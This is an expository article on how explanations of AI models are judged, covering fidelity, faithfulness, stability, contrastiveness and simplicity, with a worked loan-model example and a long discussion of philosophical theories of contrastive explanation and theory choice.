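# Criteria for evaluating explanations of AI models

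## Explanations of AI models and the criteria for judging them

An explanation of an AI model describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model works or why it gave a particular output. The field that produces such explanations is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. It exists because the models that predict best tend to have too many parameters for anyone to see directly why they gave an output. A doctor may want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to find the input that caused an error. Explanations also have a legal use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that a lender in the United States who turns an applicant down must state the principal reasons.

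All of these people need the explanation to be true of the model and to answer their question. Meeting one need does not guarantee the other. A printout of every parameter in a credit model would be true but help no applicant, while a short, sensible-sounding reason may be false. Most of the criteria that researchers have proposed address one of these two needs.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation method takes a model, and usually one input, and returns a statement about why the model gave its output. An explanation can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the whole model.

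A feature attribution gives each input feature a numerical score for its contribution to the output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found this type of explanation most often. A rationale identifies the subset of the input that mattered, such as a handful of words in a film review, without giving scores. Researchers often derive one from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest scores. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, that imitates a complex one, either across all inputs or near one input.

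Some methods return representative examples, which are cases from the data that resemble the input or show how the model typically treats inputs of that kind. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. An account of internal mechanisms describes what happens inside a network between input and output, such as which internal units carry a given piece of information.

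### A small loan model

A model might score loan applicants on three yes-or-no features: high income (A), a missed payment on record (B), and later repayment of that missed payment (C). It would approve anyone who scores above 0.6.

| Features present | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | refuse |
| A | 0.8 | approve |
| B | 0.1 | refuse |
| C | 0.4 | refuse |
| A and B | 0.3 | refuse |
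| A and C | 0.8 | approve |
| B and C | 0.5 | refuse |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | approve |

The applicant whose result needs explaining has all three features, scores 0.9 and gets the loan. Two of the other rows, C alone and A with C, could arise only through a clerical error, because an applicant can't repay a missed payment without having missed one. The model still returns a score for these rows, and many explanation methods rely on such rows.

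An unrepaid missed payment lowers the model's score, from 0.4 to 0.1 for someone without a high income and from 0.8 to 0.3 for someone with one. Oddly, a missed payment that was repaid raises the score slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9 in this applicant's case.

The simplest attribution hides one feature at a time and records how far the score falls. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes a method of this type, EXPLAIN, which averages over the values that the hidden feature might have had. For the loan model, treating a hidden feature as absent is enough. The score then falls by 0.4 without the income, by 0.1 without the missed payment and by 0.6 without the repayment, and those three numbers are the attribution. A rationale might name income and repayment. One counterfactual explanation is that the model would have refused the loan without the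 repayment, with a score of 0.3. A surrogate could be the weighted sum 0.3 + 0.35A − 0.15B + 0.25C, where each letter is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. This sum has the smallest total squared error over the eight rows of any such sum.

### Criteria about the explanation and the model

Fidelity is how closely the outputs predicted from an explanation match the model's outputs. The weighted sum gives the applicant 0.75, while the model gives 0.9. Across the eight rows, its output differs from the model's by 0.125 on average. It reaches the same decision as the model in every row, so its fidelity is perfect if only decisions are counted.

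An explanation is faithful if its account of the grounds for the output is true of the model. Many authors treat faithfulness as a synonym of fidelity, but separate terms are useful because the surrogate matches all eight decisions and still gives a false account of one of the three grounds. Its weight of −0.15 for the missed payment implies that the missed payment counted against this applicant, but in the model it counted slightly in her favour.

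An explanation is correct if it agrees with a right answer about the model that someone already knows. The table is the whole loan model, so anyone can check the statement that the applicant would have scored 0.3 without the repayment. Even here, some questions lack a single right answer. Taking the repayment away from this applicant lowers the score by 0.6, but adding it to an empty file changes nothing, so the repayment's contribution depends on which comparison one picks. Correctness is harder to check for real models because nobody has such a table. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that researchers can only generate something like it by simulation.

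An explanation method is consistent if it gives the same explanation whenever it should, for example on a repeated run or for a second model that works the same way. Hiding one feature at a time returns 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 for the applicant on every run, whereas a method that fits a surrogate to a random sample of rows may return different weights each time. If a second bank's model also approves the applicant, but because of her years in one job, the explanations of the two decisions should differ.

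Stability means that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. Suppose a clerk deletes the missed payment from the applicant's file but leaves the repayment in. Her score falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, but the attribution for the repayment drops from 0.6 to zero, because this model ignores a repayment when there is no missed payment. The attribution does badly on stability, but one that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the two files. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a faithful explanation may have to change quickly where the model does.

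Representativeness is how many of the model's cases an explanation covers. The reason "high income and a repayment" covers two of the eight rows, and the model approves both. The reason "high income" covers four, but the model refuses one of them. An attribution for this applicant alone covers one row.

### Criteria about the explanation and the person

In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not. An explanation is contrastive if it states what made the difference between the fact and a particular foil. Suppose the applicant asks why she got the loan rather than being refused like her brother. If he earns as much as she does but never repaid his missed payment, the answer is that she repaid hers. If he did repay but earns little, the answer is her income. The philosopher Peter Lipton gave an influential account of how a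 foil narrows down the relevant causes.

A selective explanation cites a few of the many causes, chosen for a reason. The approval also depended on the 0.6 threshold, the records the bank used to build the model, and the applicant having applied. A selective explanation leaves these out and mentions the repayment, perhaps with the income.

The abnormality criterion guides the choice between causes by favouring those that are unusual or break a norm. If nearly everyone who applies to this bank has a high income and very few have repaid a missed payment, the explanation should cite the repayment. The table of scores isn't enough to make that choice, because whoever applies the criterion also has to know how common each feature is, or what people expect of borrowers, and that information lies outside the model.

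Complexity is how much an explanation contains, by a stated measure, and sparsity is the special case of using few elements. The applicant's attribution has three non-zero numbers, so a one-feature reason is sparser. Another measure, which Subhash and colleagues trace to work by Bhatt and others, first turns the attributions into shares of their total, here 0.36, 0.09 and 0.55. It then takes the entropy of the shares, the sum of −p ln p over each share p, which is 0.92. Equal shares would give 1.10, the maximum for three features, and an attribution that put everything on one feature would give zero. A computer can calculate both the count of non-zero numbers and the entropy without involving readers. Low values are desirable because readers have limited time and attention, but it is an open question whether entropy tracks the effort they make.

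Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is true of the model. For example, the explanation "Your high income made up for your missed payment" is false, but most applicants and loan officers would accept it. With the repayment on file, the missed payment raised the score by 0.1, so there was nothing to make up for. The true explanation, that a repaid missed payment helped a little, is less plausible because it sounds like a mistake.

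The mismatch arises because people judge an explanation by what they know of lending, and the model may not work the way lending does. An odd-looking explanation can therefore mean either that the method has misdescribed the model or that it has accurately described a model that works oddly, and examining the explanation more closely will not show which. Robnik-Šikonja notes that an explanation can be correct when the prediction is wrong, and the other way round, though he also reports that, in practice, more accurate models have tended to allow better explanations. Nauta and colleagues cite a case from image recognition in which heatmaps that supposedly showed the grounds for a classification looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any information about the classifier. An observer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may well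 assume that the model classified the image as a bird because of that outline.

### Where the criteria come from

The criteria about the person owe most to a survey by Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, thought that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He went through more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and drew out four findings:

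1. Explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened instead of some Q, even when they leave Q unspoken.
2. People select explanations, and do so with biases. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event and settle on one or two causes out of very many.
3. Probabilities probably don't matter. A statistical generalisation satisfies people less than a cause does, so "most applicants with your record get loans" is a weak answer unless a cause comes with it.
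4. Explanations are social. They pass knowledge from one person to another, and the explainer fits them to what he or she thinks the other already believes.

Miller illustrates contrastive explanation with an imaginary program that classifies arthropods. A user asks why it labelled an image a spider and not a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. The answer is also selective, since Miller's table lists differences in eyes and wings too. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) similarly concluded from philosophy and the social sciences that why-questions about models call for contrastive, selective and socially interactive answers. In the textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar condenses Miller's survey into advice to give one or two causes, contrast them with a case in which the event would not have happened, and prefer abnormal causes.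 However, Miller's material is mostly about how people explain everyday events and each other's behaviour. It is reasonable to guess that the findings carry over to loan models and image classifiers, but this needs separate evidence.

Several of the criteria about the model come from a 2018 book chapter by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec on explaining predictions by perturbing inputs. Molnar's textbook reproduces their list and has probably brought it to more readers. Four of the properties belong to explanation methods: expressive power (the form of explanation the method can produce), translucency (how much it relies on the model's internals), portability (the range of models it works on) and algorithmic complexity (the computing it needs). Nine belong to individual explanations: accuracy on unseen data, fidelity, consistency, stability, comprehensibility, certainty, degree of importance,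 novelty and representativeness. The list consists of definitions with brief reasons. Molnar concedes that it is unclear how to measure some of the properties, and writes that comprehensibility is hard to define and "extremely important to get right".

Nauta and colleagues tried to combine the scattered proposals into one scheme of twelve properties. Six concern content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity, which is how complicated the features in the explanation are. Compactness, composition and confidence concern presentation, while context, coherence and controllability concern the user. The twelve come from conceptual papers about what a good explanation should be, so they reflect what authors have asked for, not necessarily what has been shown to help anyone. One in three of the method papers in the review met a lower standard, offering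 only anecdotal examples.

### One word for different things

These lists overlap but use different terms. Subhash and colleagues complain that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, which makes it hard to compare methods or to know what a claimed property means. They compared the formulas behind the terms and sorted nearly all of them into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). Sokol and Flach's earlier checklist for describing explanation methods, in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2020), uses yet another set of terms.

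| Meaning | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | Nauta and colleagues | Sokol and Flach |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | fidelity | correctness | soundness |
| Same result on a repeated run | stability, in part | consistency | stability |
| Same result from a similar model | consistency | consistency | consistency |
| Similar inputs, similar explanations | stability | continuity | consistency |
| Number of cases covered | representativeness | no separate term | completeness, representativeness |
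| Small size | comprehensibility, in part | compactness | parsimony |
| Surprising content | no separate term | no separate term | novelty |
| Fit with the reader's beliefs | no separate term | coherence | coherence |

"Stable", for example, has two meanings. In Molnar's version of the 2018 list, a method is stable if two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. For Sokol and Flach, it is stable if the same applicant gets the same explanation twice, and they cover the case of two similar applicants under "consistent". On the loan model, hiding one feature at a time always meets Sokol and Flach's definition of stable, but it fails Molnar's when the clerk deletes the missed payment.

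"Completeness" has at least three senses. Nauta and colleagues use it for how much of the model's behaviour an explanation describes, and Sokol and Flach use it for how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it. Subhash and colleagues report a third usage, in which an attribution is complete if its numbers add up exactly to the change in the output. The applicant's attributions add up to 1.1, but her score is only 0.5 above that of an empty file, so they are incomplete in this third sense.

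"Faithfulness" also has another meaning outside this field. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that answer questions from company documents, calls an answer faithful if the evidence available to the agent supports its factual claims. An answer can meet this standard without revealing why the model wrote it. Even when researchers agree on a definition, their measures can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a given input, and show that three established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For language models, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that three classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, gave overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Readers therefore learn little from a faithfulness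 score unless they know how it was measured.

### Kinds of evidence

Both philosophical argument and experiments on people can support a criterion. Philosophers can start from what people mean when they ask why and work out what an answer has to contain. This could show that a reply without a foil leaves the applicant's question open, but not that applicants who get a foil make better decisions. Experiments show which causes people cite and which explanations they prefer, so they are the natural source of evidence for selectivity and abnormality. But people's preference for an explanation is only weak evidence that it benefits them, and no evidence that it is true, because they may prefer the plausible falsehood about high income.

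A mathematical proof can show that an explanation method has some property for every model in a stated class, or that no method can have two particular properties at once. Proofs are the most certain kind of evidence, but they depend on their assumptions and don't show whether a property is worth having. Tests on models provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers change inputs and watch the output, or build a model whose workings they already know, and then check whether the explanation matches what they observe or already know. These tests provide evidence about fidelity, faithfulness and correctness, but how far the results apply to other models is usually uncertain.

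User studies test whether people who receive explanations do something better, such as predicting the model's next decision or catching its mistakes. The textbook chapter follows Doshi-Velez and Kim in ranking evaluations by how close they come to real use. The highest-ranked evaluations test intended users on the real task, such as radiologists using fracture-detection software. The next test lay people on a simplified task, and the lowest use proxies that involve no people, such as the depth of a decision tree. A proxy is most useful after studies with people have shown that it tracks what they can understand. Finally, observing practice shows which criteria researchers, lenders and regulators actually apply. It could reveal that a criterion is unworkable or that nobody checks it, but wide use would not make a criterion good.

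## The philosophical argument for contrastiveness

Every event has many causes, and people cite only some of them when they explain it. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that the choice also varies with the person asking. An Indian farmer may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Both are right about the causes, but they are comparing the famine with different alternatives, or foils. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, when the rains came. The lack of reserves explains why India had a famine rather than other countries that went through the same drought. The drought can't answer the second question if the other countries were just as dry, and the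 lack of reserves can't answer the first if reserves were no higher in the good years.

*Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) traces the idea that all explanation is contrastive to books by Bas van Fraassen (1980) and Alan Garfinkel (1981). Van Fraassen's example was the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This could mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he chose the apple over the other fruit, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. "He was hungry" answers the first question but not the second. Van Fraassen concluded that a why-question has a topic and a contrast class, which is a set of alternatives to the topic. Anyone who asks the question assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false.

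Garfinkel told a story in which a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. For Garfinkel, what we explain is a state of affairs together with "a definite space of alternatives to it".

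The loan applicant's question is ambiguous in the same way. She may want to know why the bank approved her rather than refusing her, why it approved her rather than her brother, or why it lent her this sum rather than a larger one. An explanation of the loan model can't answer the last question, because the model only approves or refuses applications.

### Three accounts of what answers a contrastive question

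A foil narrows down the causes, but we need a rule to determine which ones remain. Lipton compares three. In his main test case, Smith developed paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the nervous system, and Jones did not. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only a few of them do. The obvious answer to "Why did Smith rather than Jones develop paresis?" is that only Smith had syphilis.

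On the exclusion model, one explains why P happened and then observes that P ruled out Q. This can't be what people do in Smith's case, since his illness did not prevent Jones from getting ill. The model also fails when P does rule out Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude because he runs well in thin air. Williams also runs well in thin air, but Christie does not. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. The exclusion model does not capture this difference, because Johnson's victory ruled out a win by either rival.

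The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. His example was his visit to Monash University in Australia in 1979, when he might have gone to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains the choice, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. His wish to be among friends does not, because he had good friends in both places.

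Lipton finds this too generous. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he chose Monash, yet it would still meet Lewis's condition. Similarly, if Smith and Jones both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still meet the condition, because it would not have been a cause of paresis in Jones. Applying the condition to invitations in general, instead of this particular one, would exclude too much. Assuming Lewis only goes where people invite him, an invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford too, so the condition would reject the Monash invitation even when Oxford sent none.

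Lipton's own rule, the difference condition, draws on John Stuart Mill's method of difference. In Mill's method, an experimenter compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for the one earlier difference. Under Lipton's rule, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to cite something that caused P and point out that the corresponding event was absent from the case where Q failed to happen. The rule depends on what actually happened to Jones, or what Oxford actually did. Only this rule gives the intuitive verdict in all four test cases.

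| Cause cited | Intuitive verdict | Exclusion model | Lewis | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had none | explains | does not explain | explains | explains |
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had it too | does not explain | does not explain | explains | does not explain |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent none | explains | explains | explains | explains |
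| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent one too | does not explain | explains | explains | does not explain |

Lewis's rule and Lipton's also give different results for the loan. The applicant's brother earns as much as she does but never repaid his missed payment. Her income was a cause of her approval and would not have been a cause of his, so the bank could cite it under Lewis's rule. That would puzzle the brother, who has the same income. Under Lipton's difference condition, the bank could cite her repayment but not her income.

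### Difficulties with the difference condition

The condition rests on judgements about a handful of cases, and Lipton concedes that it is too simple as stated. It needs to specify which absence is the corresponding one. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. It also needs to limit how broadly a cause can be described. If the Monash invitation counts merely as "a letter from a university", any letter from Oxford would remove the difference. A bare absence may not be enough, and perhaps the missing event must be one that would have caused the foil. Some contrasts have no second case to compare, such as the mercury in a thermometer rising rather than falling. Where there are two cases, they nearly always differ in several ways, some of which favour the outcome while others work against it.

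Some of this trouble disappears when an AI model has a fixed list of input features, because the repayment entry on one file clearly corresponds to the repayment entry on the other, but the problem of several differences remains.

Sober develops the point about single cases in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. If a coin with a heavy bias towards heads lands heads rather than tails, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it didn't land tails. There is only one causal history, so the explanation doesn't depend on something missing from a second one. Similarly, if Willy and Sue belong to the same gang and toss a coin to decide who will rob the bank, the toss explains why Willy robbed it rather than Sue. Sober had once made the opposite mistake, claiming in 1986 that a contrastive question always presupposes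 a common cause, and Smith and Jones show that it doesn't. His later account allows both common and separate causes. It holds that X explains why P rather than Q if X truly and adequately describes what caused P and what caused not-Q, and if X makes P more probable than Q. The coin case also resembles that of an applicant who asks why a model approved her rather than refusing her, since a single run of the model determined both that she was approved and that she wasn't refused.

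Another objection is that a contrast can depend on something the two cases share. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, takes his example from Hodgkin and Huxley's experiments on nerve fibres. When they changed the voltage across a fibre's membrane, the first current flowed inward in seawater and outward in a sodium-free liquid. They explained this by a difference, the direction in which sodium moved, but also by something common to both cases, the membrane's increased permeability to sodium. Similarly, in the loan model, the applicant and her brother both have a missed payment, so the difference condition leaves it out. But her repayment separates them only because they share that fact, since repayment affects the model's decision only when there is a missed payment to repay. "You repaid and he didn't" is a good answer, though it omits the missed payment that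 made repaying matter.

Philosophers also disagree about what the comparison with Jones is for. Lipton suspects that someone who asks why Smith fell ill and Jones didn't wants to know only about Smith, and how his past would have differed had he stayed healthy. That question is hopelessly vague, since there are many ways of staying healthy. Naming Jones makes it more precise by holding fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities the questioner hasn't noticed. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) instead sees two explanations, one of why Smith fell ill and one of why Jones didn't, which use the same generalisation about syphilis. On either view, comparing two cases differs from comparing two possible outcomes of the same case.

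The practical advantage of a foil is easier to agree on. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete account of the causes would include many that the engine needs to run, and removing one of those might only disable the car. An explanation of why the car smokes rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault. A developer looking for the source of a wrong classification is in a similar position.

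### Whether every explanation is contrastive

Wesley Salmon denied that every explanation has a foil, because he thought a chance event could be explained without one. Suppose an urn holds one green ball for every four red ones, and someone draws a green ball at random. Salmon thought the urn's contents explain why the ball is green, but cannot explain why it is green rather than red. Sober accepts both judgements but thinks they are compatible with every explanation having a foil, because the urn's contents do explain why the ball is green rather than purple.

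Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, answers Salmon in a similar way. If a coin with a 0.35 chance of heads lands heads, one can explain why the chance was 0.35 rather than some other figure, or why the coin landed on one of its sides rather than melting. Only why it landed heads rather than tails is left unexplained. Ylikoski thinks this should remain unexplained, because anything one cited would explain tails equally well on another toss.

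These replies shift to a contrast the questioner may not have had in mind, but they also show what a random process can explain. The loan model involves no chance, whereas a language model often picks its next word at random, using probabilities it has computed. Suppose it picks a word with a probability of 0.2 when another had 0.6. On Sober's condition, the probabilities can explain why it picked that word rather than one with a probability near zero, but not why it picked that word rather than the likelier one.

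Dennis Temple tried to reduce contrastive questions to ordinary ones by arguing that "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?" Sober objects that if P excludes Q, "P and not Q" is equivalent to P, so the answer would be the same for every foil that P excludes. Yet the answer can differ between such foils. Sutton might have robbed a bank rather than a candy store because the bank held more money, and rather than a bar because bar owners keep weapons.

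Lipton's own argument against the reduction was that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact by itself. His taste for contemporary plays explained why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, since it didn't explain why he went out at all. Gijsbers adds the case of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand. When asked why, he says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. He may have explained why he chose the knife over the fire, but hardly why he is stabbing himself.

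Gijsbers infers that a contrastive explanation is part of a larger, non-contrastive one. The full explanation of P lists everything that made a difference to P, and a foil Q selects the part that made the difference between P and Q. He can therefore accept the other side's best example, in which someone asks why there is a green flame here without caring whether the alternative is a red flame or no flame. That person is asking for everything that made a difference, and adding "rather than there not being one" to the question excludes nothing new.

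Nobody can give a complete explanation of a real event. Gijsbers imagines seeing a colleague fall past his office window. The causes include the man's decision to jump, his distrust of doctors after they amputated the wrong leg, and strict gun laws that kept him from using another method, and the list has no end. Even the contrastive question "Why is he falling rather than safely indoors?" has no complete answer. Gijsbers concludes that the two sides of the debate over contrastiveness now disagree only about the word "explanation".

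This weaker result is enough for judging explanations of AI models. The criterion requires only that people who ask why usually want a fragment of the whole explanation and that the foil identifies which one, even if not every explanation is contrastive. The loan model is unusual because its table contains every contrast, so a bank could hand over the whole explanation, at least for the step from features to score. The applicant would still have to work out which rows bear on her question.

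### A formal version

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, turned the difference condition into a definition that a computer could apply. He used structural causal models, in which external variables supply the starting values and a function sets the value of each internal variable from the other variables. In a causal model of a classifier, the input features count as causes of the output even if they don't make the classified object what it is. For example, having eight legs causes the program to output "spider", though genes make the animal a spider.

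Miller distinguishes counterfactual questions from bi-factual questions. A counterfactual question has the form "Why did P happen rather than Q?", where P and Q are incompatible outcomes of a single situation and Q is hypothetical. A bi-factual question has the form "Why did P happen in this situation but Q in that one?", where both happened. The two situations may be two inputs to the same model, or the same input to an old and a new version of the model.

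Both definitions build on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's notion of an actual cause. A set of values is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The values and the outcome are both actual.
2. Changing those values, while holding some other variables at their actual values, would have removed the outcome.
3. No smaller set of values meets the first two conditions.

Miller's contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, in which x and y are different values of the same variables X. The values x belong to a cause of the fact, and the values y belong to a cause of Q, the alternative to the fact, either in a hypothetical variant of the situation or in the other actual case. The pair excludes values common to both sides, and X includes as many variables as these requirements allow. If a program labels an image a bee rather than a fly, the pairs are ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four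 wings, two wings⟩. Legs don't appear because both animals have six.

Applied to the loan, the counterfactual question "Why did the model approve me rather than refuse me?" has two answers, ⟨high income, no high income⟩ and ⟨repayment, no repayment⟩. Losing either feature would have led to a refusal. The missed payment is absent because removing it leaves a score of 0.8, which is still an approval. Bi-factual questions about the same applicant have different answers depending on the comparison:

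| Other applicant has | Other score | Features that differ | Contrastive cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | C | repayment |
| B and C | 0.5 | A | income |
| B only | 0.1 | A and C | income and repayment |
| none | 0.4 | A, B and C | income |

All three features differ for the empty file, but only the lack of income is a cause of the refusal, because adding a missed payment, a repayment or both would still lead to refusal. In the brother's case, shown in the row for A and B, the missed payment is a cause of the refusal, since he would score 0.8 without it. But his sister has a missed payment too, so it can't explain why the model treated them differently.

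Miller proves that swapping the values in the pairs swaps the outcomes, so the sister would score 0.3 without the repayment and her brother would score 0.9 with one. He grants that no proof can show that a definition of explanation is the correct one, but his theorems show that his definition is coherent and has properties that philosophers already expected. He also requires an explanation to tell people something they were unsure of, so what counts as an explanation depends on the listener as well as the model.

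### Contrastive and hypothetical questions

A hypothetical question, such as "What would the model have decided if I had had a low income?", specifies a change to the input. Anyone who can run the model can answer it, and here they would find that the score would have been 0.5 and the model would have refused. A contrastive question specifies a different output and works back to the input. Lipton describes the same asymmetry in ordinary causes. If nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit, but we can't tell whether somebody would still have struck it if it had not lit.

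Working backwards from a hypothetical outcome usually leaves too many possibilities. Five of the eight rows in the loan table end in refusal, so the applicant's file could have looked five different ways had the model refused her. Naming her brother as the contrast reduces these to one. A true answer to a hypothetical question may also explain nothing. For example, without the missed payment she would have scored 0.8 and still got the loan, but this doesn't explain why she got it.

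### What the criterion requires of explanation methods

A counterfactual explanation comes close to being contrastive, because it describes a change that would have produced another output. When there are only two possible outputs, the foil is always the other one. When there are more, the method has to find a change that produces the particular foil. In Miller's table of animals, the program labels a bee without its stinger "unknown", so removing the stinger doesn't explain why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly".

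Miller complained in 2021 that most methods for answering why-not questions were counterfactual but not contrastive, because they did not explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. For instance, if a method prints an altered loan file, the reader has to find the altered line. He also knew of no method for bi-factual questions, although some intensive-care clinicians in an earlier study had asked to see similar past patients whose diagnoses might differ. A method that returns a single counterfactual may also return one that doesn't answer the question. Its output could correctly state that the model would have refused the applicant if her income were low, when she is comparing herself with a brother who earns the same.

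Class-contrastive attribution applies the idea to numerical scores. It measures how much each feature widens the gap between the scores for the chosen class and the foil, rather than how much it raises the chosen class's score alone. If hiding a bird's beak lowers the scores for "crow" and "magpie" equally, the beak gets zero, however much it helped establish that the animal is a bird. With two classes, the method changes only the scale of the attributions. If the loan model's score for refusal is one minus its score for approval, each attribution doubles, from 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.8, 0.2 and 1.2.

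Tests on models provide some evidence that explanations work better when the foil is built in from the start. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina et al., 2026) explains why a recommender system ranked one item above another. Its method scores the items in a user's history and removes the highest-scoring ones until the two recommendations change places. On one film recommender, a version trained on the gap between the two items reversed the order for 80% of users, removing an average of 24 films when it succeeded. The earlier method it builds on, which explains one recommendation at a time, reversed the order for 72% of users and removed an average of 33 films. Combining two of these single-item explanations afterwards worked for only 65%.

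The version trained on the gap between the two scores reached the most users in five of the six combinations of recommender and dataset. In the sixth, it lost to a rival that also uses this gap. However, the test measures what the method was trained to do, and a list of 24 films is contrastive but not selective. User studies are needed to find out whether people understand such explanations better.

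An attribution method has a foil even when nobody has chosen one. To credit a feature, the method must compare the actual input with a baseline, such as a blank image, an average applicant or the same file with the feature removed. The attribution answers the bi-factual question of why the actual input gets one score but the baseline gets another. If the baseline is the brother's file, the method credits the whole gap of 0.6 to the repayment. If it is the file of someone who has only B and C, the method credits the whole gap of 0.4 to the income. If it is an empty file, the gap is 0.5 and all three features differ, so the method needs a rule for dividing the gap among them, such as Shapley values.

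Hiding one feature at a time uses a different baseline for each feature, so 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 come from three separate comparisons. They therefore don't add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the score of any single baseline.

The baseline can also have the wrong outcome. Suppose the typical application at this bank shows a high income and no missed payments. It scores 0.8, and the bank approves it. An attribution that uses it as the baseline accounts for the extra 0.1 in the applicant's score. This may explain well why she scored 0.9 rather than 0.8, but it doesn't explain why the bank approved her rather than refusing her.

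## Philosophical arguments for simplicity, scope and internal consistency

Naming a foil narrows what an explanation has to cite, but two explanations can still answer the same question and fit the same facts. Suppose an auditor knows the loan model only from its past decisions, and nobody with a high income and an unrepaid missed payment has applied yet. One explanation is that the model approves everyone with a high income. Another is that it approves them unless they have an unrepaid missed payment. Both fit every decision on record. Philosophers of science call the problem of choosing between such explanations "theory choice".

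Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also face this problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two teams whose accounts of the mechanism inside the same model both seem valid but contradict each other. To choose between such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory virtues", features that make an explanation preferable and, in their view, more likely to be true.

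### Explanation by law

Much of the modern debate goes back to the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes an explanation under this model as a valid argument from true premises to the fact being explained. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the argument must be invalid without it. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of the Sun and Mars, and Mars's present position and velocity together explain where Mars will be next month. A generalisation that is true only by accident does not explain its instances. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, that doesn't explain why any one of them is.

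Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected. Counterexamples suggest this isn't enough. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the Sun and the laws of light. One can also deduce the height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Wesley Salmon added the example of a man who takes birth control pills. One can deduce that he won't get pregnant, since no man who takes them does, but the pills are irrelevant.

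The loan model allows both mistakes. It approves only people with high incomes, so the applicant's approval implies that she has a high income but doesn't explain why. It also approves everyone with a high income, a repayment and brown eyes, though it has no information about eye color. Hempel's conditions also don't rank two arguments that both meet them.

### Kuhn's five criteria

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five characteristics of a good theory:

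1. Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
2. Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
3. Scope: its consequences extend far beyond the observations that prompted it.
4. Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated.
5. Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to new relationships among known ones.

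Kuhn thought these criteria were standard and important but couldn't determine which theory to choose. Scientists can legitimately disagree about how to apply each one, and the criteria often conflict. Even accuracy can favor different theories in different respects. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly addressed. But the phlogiston theory could account for metals resembling each other more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which success mattered more.

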